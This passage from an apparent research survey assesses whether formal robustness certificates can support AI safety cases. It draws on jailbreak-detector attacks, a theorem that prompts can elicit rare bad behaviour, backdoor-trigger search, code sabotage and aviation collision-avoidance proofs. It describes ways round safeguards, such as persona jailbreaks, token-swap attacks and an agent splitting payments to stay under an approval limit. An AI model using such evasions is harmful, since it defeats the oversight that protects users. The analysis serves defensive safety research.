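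If the spacing is similar, the original is the only text in the certified set that a user could type, because no sequence of tokens produces the other combinations of vectors. The certificates protect against someone who can feed vectors into the model directly, but that person often has the weights and could retrain the model instead.

Results are weaker for sets built from real text. Two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer both achieved the best possible result on a ball of radius 0.002. When the researchers instead used the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, they could certify that the most-attended token stayed the same in only 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other, across three sets of paraphrases. Larger balls also give weak results. When Ataei let every vector entering a GPT-2 head move by 1% of its length, only two of 6,480 combinations of head,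 prompt and position had a token that provably dominated the attention.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) compares certified radii with actual edits. The certified model is a fully linear toy classifier of toxic comments with a state of eight numbers. At a radius of 0.0001, smaller than the average effect of dropping a letter from a word, the proof covered 59% of the comments that the model classified correctly. At 0.001, which reaches the closest pairs of synonyms, it covered 26% of them, and only 12% of the toxic ones.

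Thapliyal also built a larger jailbreak detector, which the proof doesn't cover. It flagged 517 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. An attack that made small changes to the token vectors lowered its average score on 20 direct requests only from 3.681 to 3.675, and every request stayed above the threshold. Attacks that replaced whole tokens succeeded 93% of the time with access to the score alone, and 100% with access to the weights. Some of those swaps may also have removed the harmful meaning, so the true success rates could be lower. Even so, the detector's stability under small vector changes barely predicted its stability under token swaps.

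(Thapliyal argues that the recurrent design is worth having because a plain linear probe, which detected harmful prompts at least as well, can't provide a certificate. This is a mistake, because averaging the token vectors keeps the probe linear, and linear classifiers are easy to certify exactly.)

Synonym sets at least contain real text, but they leave out the most damaging edits. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) reports that synonym swaps changed the internal representations of GPT models comparatively little. On all six models tested, HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, disturbed the output more than random replacements at the same positions.

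Certificates for token edits cover any replacement, including the attacker's best one. A certificate for six replaced tokens in a 200-token prompt covers about $10^{39}$ variants, but there are about $10^{940}$ texts of that length. A jailbreak that recasts the request as a story or a translation exercise changes far more than six tokens.

Long documents and tool outputs pose a further problem because an edit certificate needs an original to count edits from. When an AI agent opens a web page that an attacker wrote from scratch, there is no clean version of the page, and the natural perturbation set is "any text in this position". Erase-and-check covers added text whatever its content, but only up to a length limit that a web page can easily exceed. VALID's bound on exact answers holds for every prompt, but nobody has proved anything comparable for a large transformer without a wrapper.

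### The property that would have to hold

Refusal, like most of the properties that a safety case needs, is a property of the whole response, so an unchanged next token is little evidence of whether a model refuses. If the reply to a harmful request starts with "I", the rest could be "can't help with that" or "can walk you through it". The certificate can also fail when the model still refuses, for example if a small edit changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately".

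Some of these harms have no usable definition. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the system believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A requirement never to lie raises the same problems.

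Sabotage raises another difficulty, because no test of the code alone can distinguish a security hole that a model plants on purpose from an identical one that it leaves by accident. A verifier could catch both by checking the code against a full specification of what it should do, but most software has no such specification.

Properties of form are much easier. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a network that should accept a text only if every key from one list is immediately followed by a value from another. The table applies the same questions to specifications closer to a safety case.

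| Specification | Can one write down the input set? | Can one write down the property? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token unchanged under small embedding changes | Yes | Yes | For small models |
| Refusal stable under a few token edits | Yes, around a given prompt | Only through a classifier that recognises refusals | For a wrapped model that votes between refusing and complying |
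| No listed secret leaked | Yes | Yes for exact strings, no for hints or paraphrases | For one prompt and short answers |
| No backdoor trigger of up to three tokens | Yes, for a list of base prompts | Only if the hidden behaviour is known and definable | For single tokens, by trying them all |
| No sabotage in code | Yes, for a list of tasks | Only as agreement with a full specification | For small programs that have one |
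| No deception | Only as "every possible conversation" | No | No |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a developer can try every single-token trigger at a given position in 50,000 runs. Trying every three-token trigger would take $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ runs, or four years at a million runs per second, for one prompt and one position. The specification must limit the trigger's form because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

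The row on secrets is the most promising for a safety case, since a developer can list passwords and keys exactly. But a model could satisfy a specification about exact strings and still reveal a password by spelling it backwards or giving one letter at a time over several turns.

### A network can be robust and wrong

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual definition of local robustness, which requires only that the label stay the same near an input, not that it be correct. A filter that passes a request for nerve gas and every variant of it meets this definition, as does a filter that passes everything.

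This is easy to fix where correct labels exist. The specification can require the correct label, and the better studies count only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. Erase-and-check similarly starts from harmful prompts that the filter already catches.

In deployment, though, incoming prompts are unlabelled. A certificate computed for one of them shows only that the filter's verdict is stable, so evidence that the verdict is correct still has to come from tests on labelled prompts. The objection is therefore a strong one against treating a live certificate as a sign that an answer is safe, but it has little force against a certified accuracy figure on a test set.

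### Robustness can mean ignoring changes that matter

A small change to an input sometimes changes the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a certificate that covers such changes. They took a digit classifier proven to label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel moved by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they looked for changes within that limit that would make people see a different digit.

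Their algorithm finds the training image of another class that is most similar to the original after small shifts and rotations, then moves the original towards it. They also made some images by hand. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label.

| Largest change to a pixel | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
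| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

At 0.4, the certified classifier agreed with people on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the classifier's answer stayed the same even on images where it should have changed.

The same thing can happen with text. "How do I make a pipe bomb?" and "How do I make a bath bomb?" differ by one word, so a filter that provably blocks every one-word variant of the first question also blocks the second. The same filter can't also be certified to allow every one-word variant of the second question, because it would then have to allow the first.

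Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure under which two inputs are close only if they deserve the same answer is as hard as solving the original task. If every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class, one labelled example per class is enough to classify everything, because the nearest example always has the right label. Anyone who could specify the perfect perturbation set could therefore classify inputs without the network.

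The argument is weaker for safety filters because blocking the bath bomb question is annoying, while allowing the pipe bomb question is dangerous. A developer may therefore accept a certificate that guarantees some harmless requests will be blocked too. Current embedding-space certificates also cover regions far too small to include requests that deserve different answers, so the argument mainly limits how far researchers can usefully enlarge them. A ball small enough that the right answer never changes may contain nothing an attacker would send, and enlarging it to include real attacks will probably also bring in requests that deserve a different answer.

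A refuted specification doesn't always reveal a flaw in the network. Afzal and colleagues checked counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for two networks. The network's new label was a reasonable reading of the altered image in 79 of 695 cases for handwritten digits and 35 of 615 for small colour photographs. One altered 0, for instance, looked like a 6.

### The oracle makes errors too

If a distance can't capture meaning, a specification can instead require that an oracle never rejects the model's response, as BEAVER's specifications do. The difficulty is then making the oracle accurate. Afzal and colleagues built an oracle from nine digit classifiers, which accepted any label that at least three of them gave. When they checked its verdicts on the 695 digit counterexamples by eye, they found that 57 were wrong. The oracle had accepted 13 real errors and rejected 44 reasonable labels.

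How much this matters depends on which harmful responses the oracle misses. Let $V$ be the proved upper bound on the probability that the oracle rejects a response, and let $h$ be the probability that the response is actually harmful. If the oracle misses a share $m$ of the model's harmful responses, then it rejects at least $h(1-m)$ of all responses, so

$$h \;\le\; \frac{V}{1-m}$$

With $V$ at one in a million and $m$ at 1%, the bound on harm is barely looser than the bound on rejections, so an imperfect oracle is not a serious problem in itself. But $m$ must be the miss rate for the harmful responses that this model produces to these prompts, and the rate measured on a test set may be very different. If an attacker finds a style of answer that the oracle misses 99.9% of the time, the bound on harm rises to one in a thousand, although $V$ hasn't changed.

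Training can have the same effect as an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy for harm can match people's judgements well in normal situations but diverge from them once a system optimises against it. A model trained to satisfy the oracle may end up giving just the harmful responses that the oracle accepts.

The objection doesn't apply where the oracle is exact. A program that searches for a listed password is always right about whether the password is there, and a type checker is always right about types if its code is correct. An oracle is also a separate, fixed program that outsiders can improve and can test more easily than a whole model. A developer who relies on a learned oracle needs separate evidence about its miss rate under attack, because a proof about the language model doesn't provide it.

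### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it completely, some prompt will bring it out. This seems to rule out any guarantee.

They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

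$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and it can be tiny. The attacker writes sentences that are typical of $P_-$. Each one is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, so it shifts the mixture towards the bad component, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$, the odds after $n$ sentences are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$, and the bad component takes over once $n$ exceeds $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$. The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, of

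$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how close the model's average behaviour score has to come to the bad component's limit, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The attack's length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so making the bad component much rarer hardly helps. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 for models in the Llama family. With $\alpha = 10^{-16}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives an attack of three sentences for $\beta = 20$ and nine for $\beta = 5$. Drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\log(1000)/\beta$ to that length, about a third of a sentence for $\beta = 20$. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

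Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The fitted values predicted a switch after about three sentences, and the original changed its behaviour when the prompt reached a similar length. But the retrained copy is only a stand-in for the bad component, because nobody knows how to extract a real one.

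The theorem also requires more than a positive probability of bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that $P_-$ behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, and that it stays distinguishable from $P_+$ however long the text gets. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a million each time, whatever came before. No prompt makes that behaviour more likely. The model has no component with a fixed weight that keeps misbehaving, because a run of $n$ harmful sentences has probability $10^{-6n}$, which soon falls below any fixed $\alpha > 0$.

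Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they pick up a persona from the text they read. Jailbreaks that ask for a malicious character work roughly as the theorem describes.

All of this is consistent with a certificate, because several new sentences lie far outside an embedding ball or a set of small edits, and the theorem doesn't cover a wrapper that blocks an output whatever the prompt was. A strict limit on prompt length would also help in theory, as Wolf and colleagues point out, but the limit would have to be a few sentences, and frontier models accept prompts as long as books. The theorem does undermine using a certificate to argue that a model is safe against attackers because it is stable near ordinary prompts and its average failure rate is tiny.

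### Undecidability is not the obstacle

There are many questions about programs that no algorithm can answer in every case, and the same is true of some questions about transformers. Sälzer and colleagues studied transformers that accept or reject a text, and asked whether an algorithm can decide if a given transformer accepts at least one text. Verification includes this question, because proving that a network never accepts a forbidden input means showing that no input is both forbidden and accepted.

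For texts of unlimited length and a type of transformer common in theoretical work, the problem is undecidable. No program can be fully automatic, sound and complete for all such networks. (Incomplete verifiers remain possible.)

The problem becomes decidable when inputs have a maximum length, as they do for every deployed model. There are then finitely many texts, and a program can in principle run the network on each of them. Sälzer and colleagues proved this for any computable transformer. The problem is also decidable without a length limit if the network computes with a fixed number of bits, as real networks do. The same reasoning extends to models that write text, as long as their output also has a maximum length.

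The remaining obstacle is computation time. Trying every text is infeasible even for short ones. Cleverer methods may exist for particular networks, but the bounded problem is NP-complete even in its easier form. For fixed-width arithmetic without a length limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so the worst cases provably take exponential time even on an idealised machine that always guesses right. Verifying deployed language models is therefore not mathematically impossible, but it can still be impractical.

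### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to close the gap between outputs and harms by modelling the world as well. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

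They grade each part on a scale. World models range from none at all, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from a panel of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers range from informal tests to sound bounds and proofs short enough for a person to read. A robustness certificate scores high on the verifier scale, but its specification is narrow and it has no world model.

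The verifier can check each output before it takes effect instead of analysing the network, so, as with other wrappers, the model can be any size. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, and the verifier proves that the two programs behave the same way. The proof holds even if the model is misaligned.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." The developer now has to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Other critics make a similar point with the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified its software, but their proof covered bugs in the program. It didn't guarantee that the craft would land, or even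 that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this and answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The formula is right, but keeping the probability of failure below one in ten million over a year of hourly steps requires an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-11}$. Only evidence about the world can support such a number, and that evidence would have the same problem as a clean test record.

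Supporters of the approach reply that a world model needn't be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be completely reliable. They also propose monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still holds, so some critics' objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless seems unfair. But a monitor helps only if the divergence shows up before the damage is done.

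Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids such assumptions, but it doesn't show that the explicit ones are true. They further argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough world model must be possible. But the defender's task is harder than the attacker's, because the defender's model has to cover every route to harm and an attacker needs to predict only one.

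How hard it is to verify that a DNA synthesis machine is safe depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that such machines should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for people, and says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that they meant something simpler, that the machine should provably make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A verifier can check this because it only has to compare sequences with the list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions both machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The critics are right that the second would need biology we don't yet have. The first avoids this problem by leaving the board to make the hard judgement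 about which sequences are safe.

Supporters also concede that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. They see better prospects in areas with good scientific models, such as power grids and supply chains. The approach could still help when a general-purpose language model produces something with a narrow specification, such as a translated program or an order for DNA. The guarantee would not cover the model's ordinary conversations, including requests for help with a weapon.

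## How certificates already serve as evidence for small learned components

Engineers already use proofs about small, single-purpose neural networks as safety evidence. The best-studied case is a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 prototype networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: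 the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used their exact solver to check ten properties, some on one network and others on most of the networks.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are best) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
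| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
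| Three other consistency checks | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was wrong. The violation after "weak left" was a real error that simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network.

One of these proofs took 50 hours for a single network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of the 2026 verification competition answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

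### Safe decisions and unsafe flights

Each of these properties concerns a single run of a network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of runs and on how the aircraft move between runs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) therefore calls such properties "sanity checks".

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole flights guided by the original networks. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the situations in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. If the search got back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range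 of each other, it had found a complete flight ending in a collision.

The analysis found a collision within about a minute, and replaying the flight without rounding produced the collision again. The analysis assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded instantly to commands, and the intruder flew in a straight line. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

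Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were approaching the same altitude, and only about seven ended in a collision. The fastest aircraft in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

A proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. It covers the system with rounded inputs, not the original networks.

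Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved whole-flight safety for similar networks that they trained themselves, but the proofs were sensitive to their assumptions. For horizontal turns, the proof held when the intruder flew straight and slightly slower than the aircraft. It failed when the speeds were equal or when position measurements could be off by 5%. For climbs and descents, it failed if the pilot could take three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing its advice. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. A failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

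Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the time limit. They took a set of manoeuvres that earlier researchers had proved safe for all future time, and checked whether a network always selects one of them. For vertical advice against an intruder in level flight, this held for two of the eight networks they analysed. The other six had thousands of unsafe regions each. In one such region, the network advises descending after the pilot has been told to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

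Another way to get a guarantee is to keep part of the original table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran simplified collision-avoidance networks on every entry of the tables they were trained on, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In the best designs the networks got at least 97% of entries right, so the stored part was small. The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but this check doesn't cover points in between. An earlier version used verifiers to cover whole boxes of inputs. The system is also only as safe as the table, and Teuber and colleagues note that researchers had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

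### What the aviation regulator asks for

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace studied the use of formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. The 2023 report, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can help show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended. It recommends no particular tool and says the methods need to scale better. Cofer (2023), presenting the project, calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for several of EASA's certification objectives.

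EASA sets these objectives in its published concept paper, Issue 02. According to Christensen and colleagues, applicants have to give numerical bounds on how well the network generalises, check it against its requirements, and show that it is stable and robust throughout its operating domain. They add that statistical testing alone isn't enough. The guidance leaves the choice of tools open, so applicants can use a formal proof to meet an objective but don't have to.

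The rules are still changing. In late 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. When EASA (2026) described its approach to other aviation authorities in September, a third issue of the concept paper was still a proposal.

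Approval has also been limited to less critical systems. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into ordinary aviation assurance only up to level C, for tasks such as reading runway signs. Standard verification methods don't suffice for levels A and B, which cover failures with worse consequences.

### Where a proof enters the argument

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each has a template for the argument its evidence should support.

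In the requirements stage, engineers turn a safety requirement on the whole system into requirements they can check on the network. In the verification stage, they have to show that the trained network meets each one, by testing it on fresh data or by formal proof. A proof can therefore replace or strengthen the tests for one requirement. It can't show that the requirement was the right one, which was the problem with the ACAS Xu properties, or that the network will get the inputs it was designed for.

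*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) works through the earlier steps for a car that parks itself. The system requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while the car is moving. A fault tree, which is a diagram of an accident's possible causes, traces a collision to a failure to detect a person, and that failure to fog, poor light and speed. The paper divides each condition into measurable categories, such as visibility below 60 metres for the thickest fog, so that the car can measure the conditions and check whether it is still inside its operating domain.

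*Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu in York's guidance, suggests proofs that rule out one particular error. For example, if a network labels a driver's reactions as slow, medium or fast, a verifier can prove that no input close to a "fast" example gets the label "slow". A hazard analysis can identify which mix-ups are dangerous enough to need such a proof. Grese and Pasareanu also propose using the verified regions as guards during operation, so that the system can detect when an input falls outside them.

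### Steering between the test cases

Networks that steer from camera images are harder to certify, because an image has thousands of input values. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoided this problem by letting only one number vary. They trained four networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units to steer a simulated car at a constant 20 miles per hour, two on a highway and two on an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

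At regular points along the road, the simulator produced a clear image and, for example, a foggy one from exactly the same position. The verifier then covered every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

They split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image.

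The limit on that movement comes from the width of the lane. The car has $d = 0.668$ metres to spare on each side. With speed $v$ and distance $L$ between the axles, a constant steering error $\delta$ moves the car sideways by $v^2T^2\delta/2L$ in $T$ seconds, so the largest tolerable error is

$$\delta = \frac{2Ld}{v^2T^2}$$

With $T = 1.85$ seconds, the limit is about 0.84 degrees. A network passed if its average steering change over the whole route stayed within this limit, even if the fog's strength varied from point to point.

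| Road | Training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway | mixed | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Main road | clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Main road | mixed | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

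No certified network left its lane in the test drives. The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose $T$ from those drives. In the two cases where the network drove well without a certificate, withholding the certificate was correct. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog and darkness, varying along the road, that pushed the average past the limit.

The evidence for the title's claim about failures between test cases comes from the clear-trained network on the main road. In full fog its average steering change was 69% of the limit, and at 41% strength it was 101%. For low sun it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. Checking only the full-strength images would therefore have passed a network that left its lane on every drive. But those drives took place at full strength, where the average was within the limit, so the failures at intermediate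 strengths can't explain the lane departures. Nobody tested the network's driving at intermediate strengths, and a blend of two images may not look like thinner fog.

The average is also a weak safety criterion. The main road has 133 checkpoints about 1.6 seconds apart. A steering error of ten times the limit at three checkpoints in a row would probably take the car out of its lane, but it would add only 30/133, or 23%, of the limit to the average. The team had first used the worst single image as the criterion, but this rejected networks that drove well. The proof bounds average steering at fixed positions, and the test drives link that bound to staying in the lane.

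### What these cases have in common

These successes share five conditions, though not every case meets all of them fully.

The small learned components that have certificates take inputs with physical meaning, and few quantities vary independently. ACAS Xu has five inputs. The smallest steering networks have 7,056, but only one quantity varies, and the relevant number is how many quantities can change independently. A prompt has no comparable quantity to vary, because points between the embeddings of two prompts don't correspond to any text.

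The ACAS Xu networks and the parking system each have a written operating domain. The networks cover stated ranges of distance and speed, and the parking system can detect thick fog and stop. A developer can also write down what a language model is for, but people can type anything, and no instrument reliably detects when a request falls outside the permitted domain.

**Requirements from a hazard analysis.** The collision-avoidance work defines a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Developers can also analyse a language model's hazards through threat modelling, but it is hard to turn "does not help with a weapon" into a property of the output. *Science of Safe AI* says that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for control systems and depends more on context.

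Of these conditions, a language model comes closest to meeting the requirement for a frozen network, since the weights of a released version can stay fixed. But a new system prompt, tool or document can change the model's behaviour as much as retraining would, so a proof has to cover those as well. The proof also has to be repeated for each new release, and releases are frequent.

These small components sit inside a larger system that limits the damage from their errors. A collision-avoidance network can only choose from a short list of advice, and in the design that Christensen and colleagues use, the pilot checks whether the advice is safe to follow. The bearing estimate goes to a maintenance crew. A chatbot's answer goes straight to the user, and the developer has no control over what happens next. An AI agent that works through tools is easier to contain, because software can block an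 action before it takes effect.

### The closest parts of a frontier deployment

Small networks used alongside a language model meet more of these conditions than the model does. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* suggests using classifiers like those in the safeNLP benchmark to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. Such a classifier is small and frozen, but it shares the weakness of the guard classifiers discussed earlier, which is that an attacker chooses the text rather than the embedding coordinates.

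I think a better candidate is a network that uses a few measured quantities to decide whether an agent's action needs human approval. For payments, these could be the amount, the age of the account and the number of payments in the past hour. The developer can write down the range of each, and a doubtful payment can wait. A verifier could prove that a larger amount never lowers the network's risk score. A fixed limit, such as requiring approval for every payment above $1,000, can be enforced with an ordinary line of code, without a proof about a network.

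The lesson of the ACAS Xu collisions applies here too. An agent that can't send $1,000 without approval might still send $900 twenty times. To prevent that, the requirement has to cover the total of a series of payments, and the network or the code around it has to track that total.

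## Where a certificate fits in a safety argument

A proof about a network that screens an agent's payments supports a claim about the agent only if other conditions hold, for example that every payment goes through that network. Safety engineers write these conditions down, often in a diagram, so that a reviewer can challenge each one separately.

### Two notations

In claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE), a claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a new kind of cyberattack". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it.

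That explanation usually depends on a side-claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim rests on monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. The side-claim is that these activities follow one another without a gap. Without it, time limits on the three activities don't guarantee seven days. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful test of the emergency procedure, which counts only if the test resembled a real emergency.

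A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument. In the example, staff might not follow the procedure under pressure. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a harmful request that got past a certified filter. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a bug in the verifier. Most objections to certificates are of the third kind, undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim even if the evidence is sound. For instance, attackers may work outside the certified set.

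The other common format is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists its six elements: goals (the claims), strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. The top goal in the paper's example is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers each hazard in turn, on the assumption that engineers have identified all of them. Proofs about individual hazards can't support that assumption.

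A robustness certificate would be a solution in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and its perturbation set would belong in the context. A developer could enter the side-claims as assumptions, but making them goals is safer because goals, unlike assumptions, need supporting evidence.

### What frontier templates contain

Buhl and colleagues expect the first frontier safety cases to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause catastrophic harm. They sketch a case that sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and uses tests to show that the model stays below them. Once models cross those lines, developers will need to argue instead that safeguards prevent harm, that the model reliably avoids causing it, or that other AI systems have verified this. They think formal verification might eventually help support these later arguments.

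Goemans and colleagues provide a template for making the inability argument about cyberattacks. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This means both that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. A certificate for a filter can't support the claim about conventional attacks, because that claim has to hold with the filter removed.

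Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only serves to approve a decision already made. They recommend identifying hazards first and collecting evidence about them throughout development. For certificates, this means choosing the specification based on the hazard. A developer who starts with what a verifier can prove, and then looks for a safety claim it could support, is likely to end up with paper safety.

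Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families, one of which is formal methods. About three times as many of the studies use test results as formal proofs. Lee and colleagues also say a reviewer should check whether a formal proof is sound, whether the tool is qualified for the job, whether the verified model matches the system in use, and whether the proof covers the critical properties. These checks are more useful for certificates than the classification is, because each one can become a side-claim.

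### What developers and regulators ask for

Formal certificates don't appear to be part of current frontier safety practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risks stay low. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the argument would probably include a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's own plan for such models relies on classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence.

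The policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its evaluations, its safeguards and how effective those safeguards are. Formal proofs aren't among the required contents, but nothing in the requirements would prevent Anthropic from using one as part of its case about jailbreaks.

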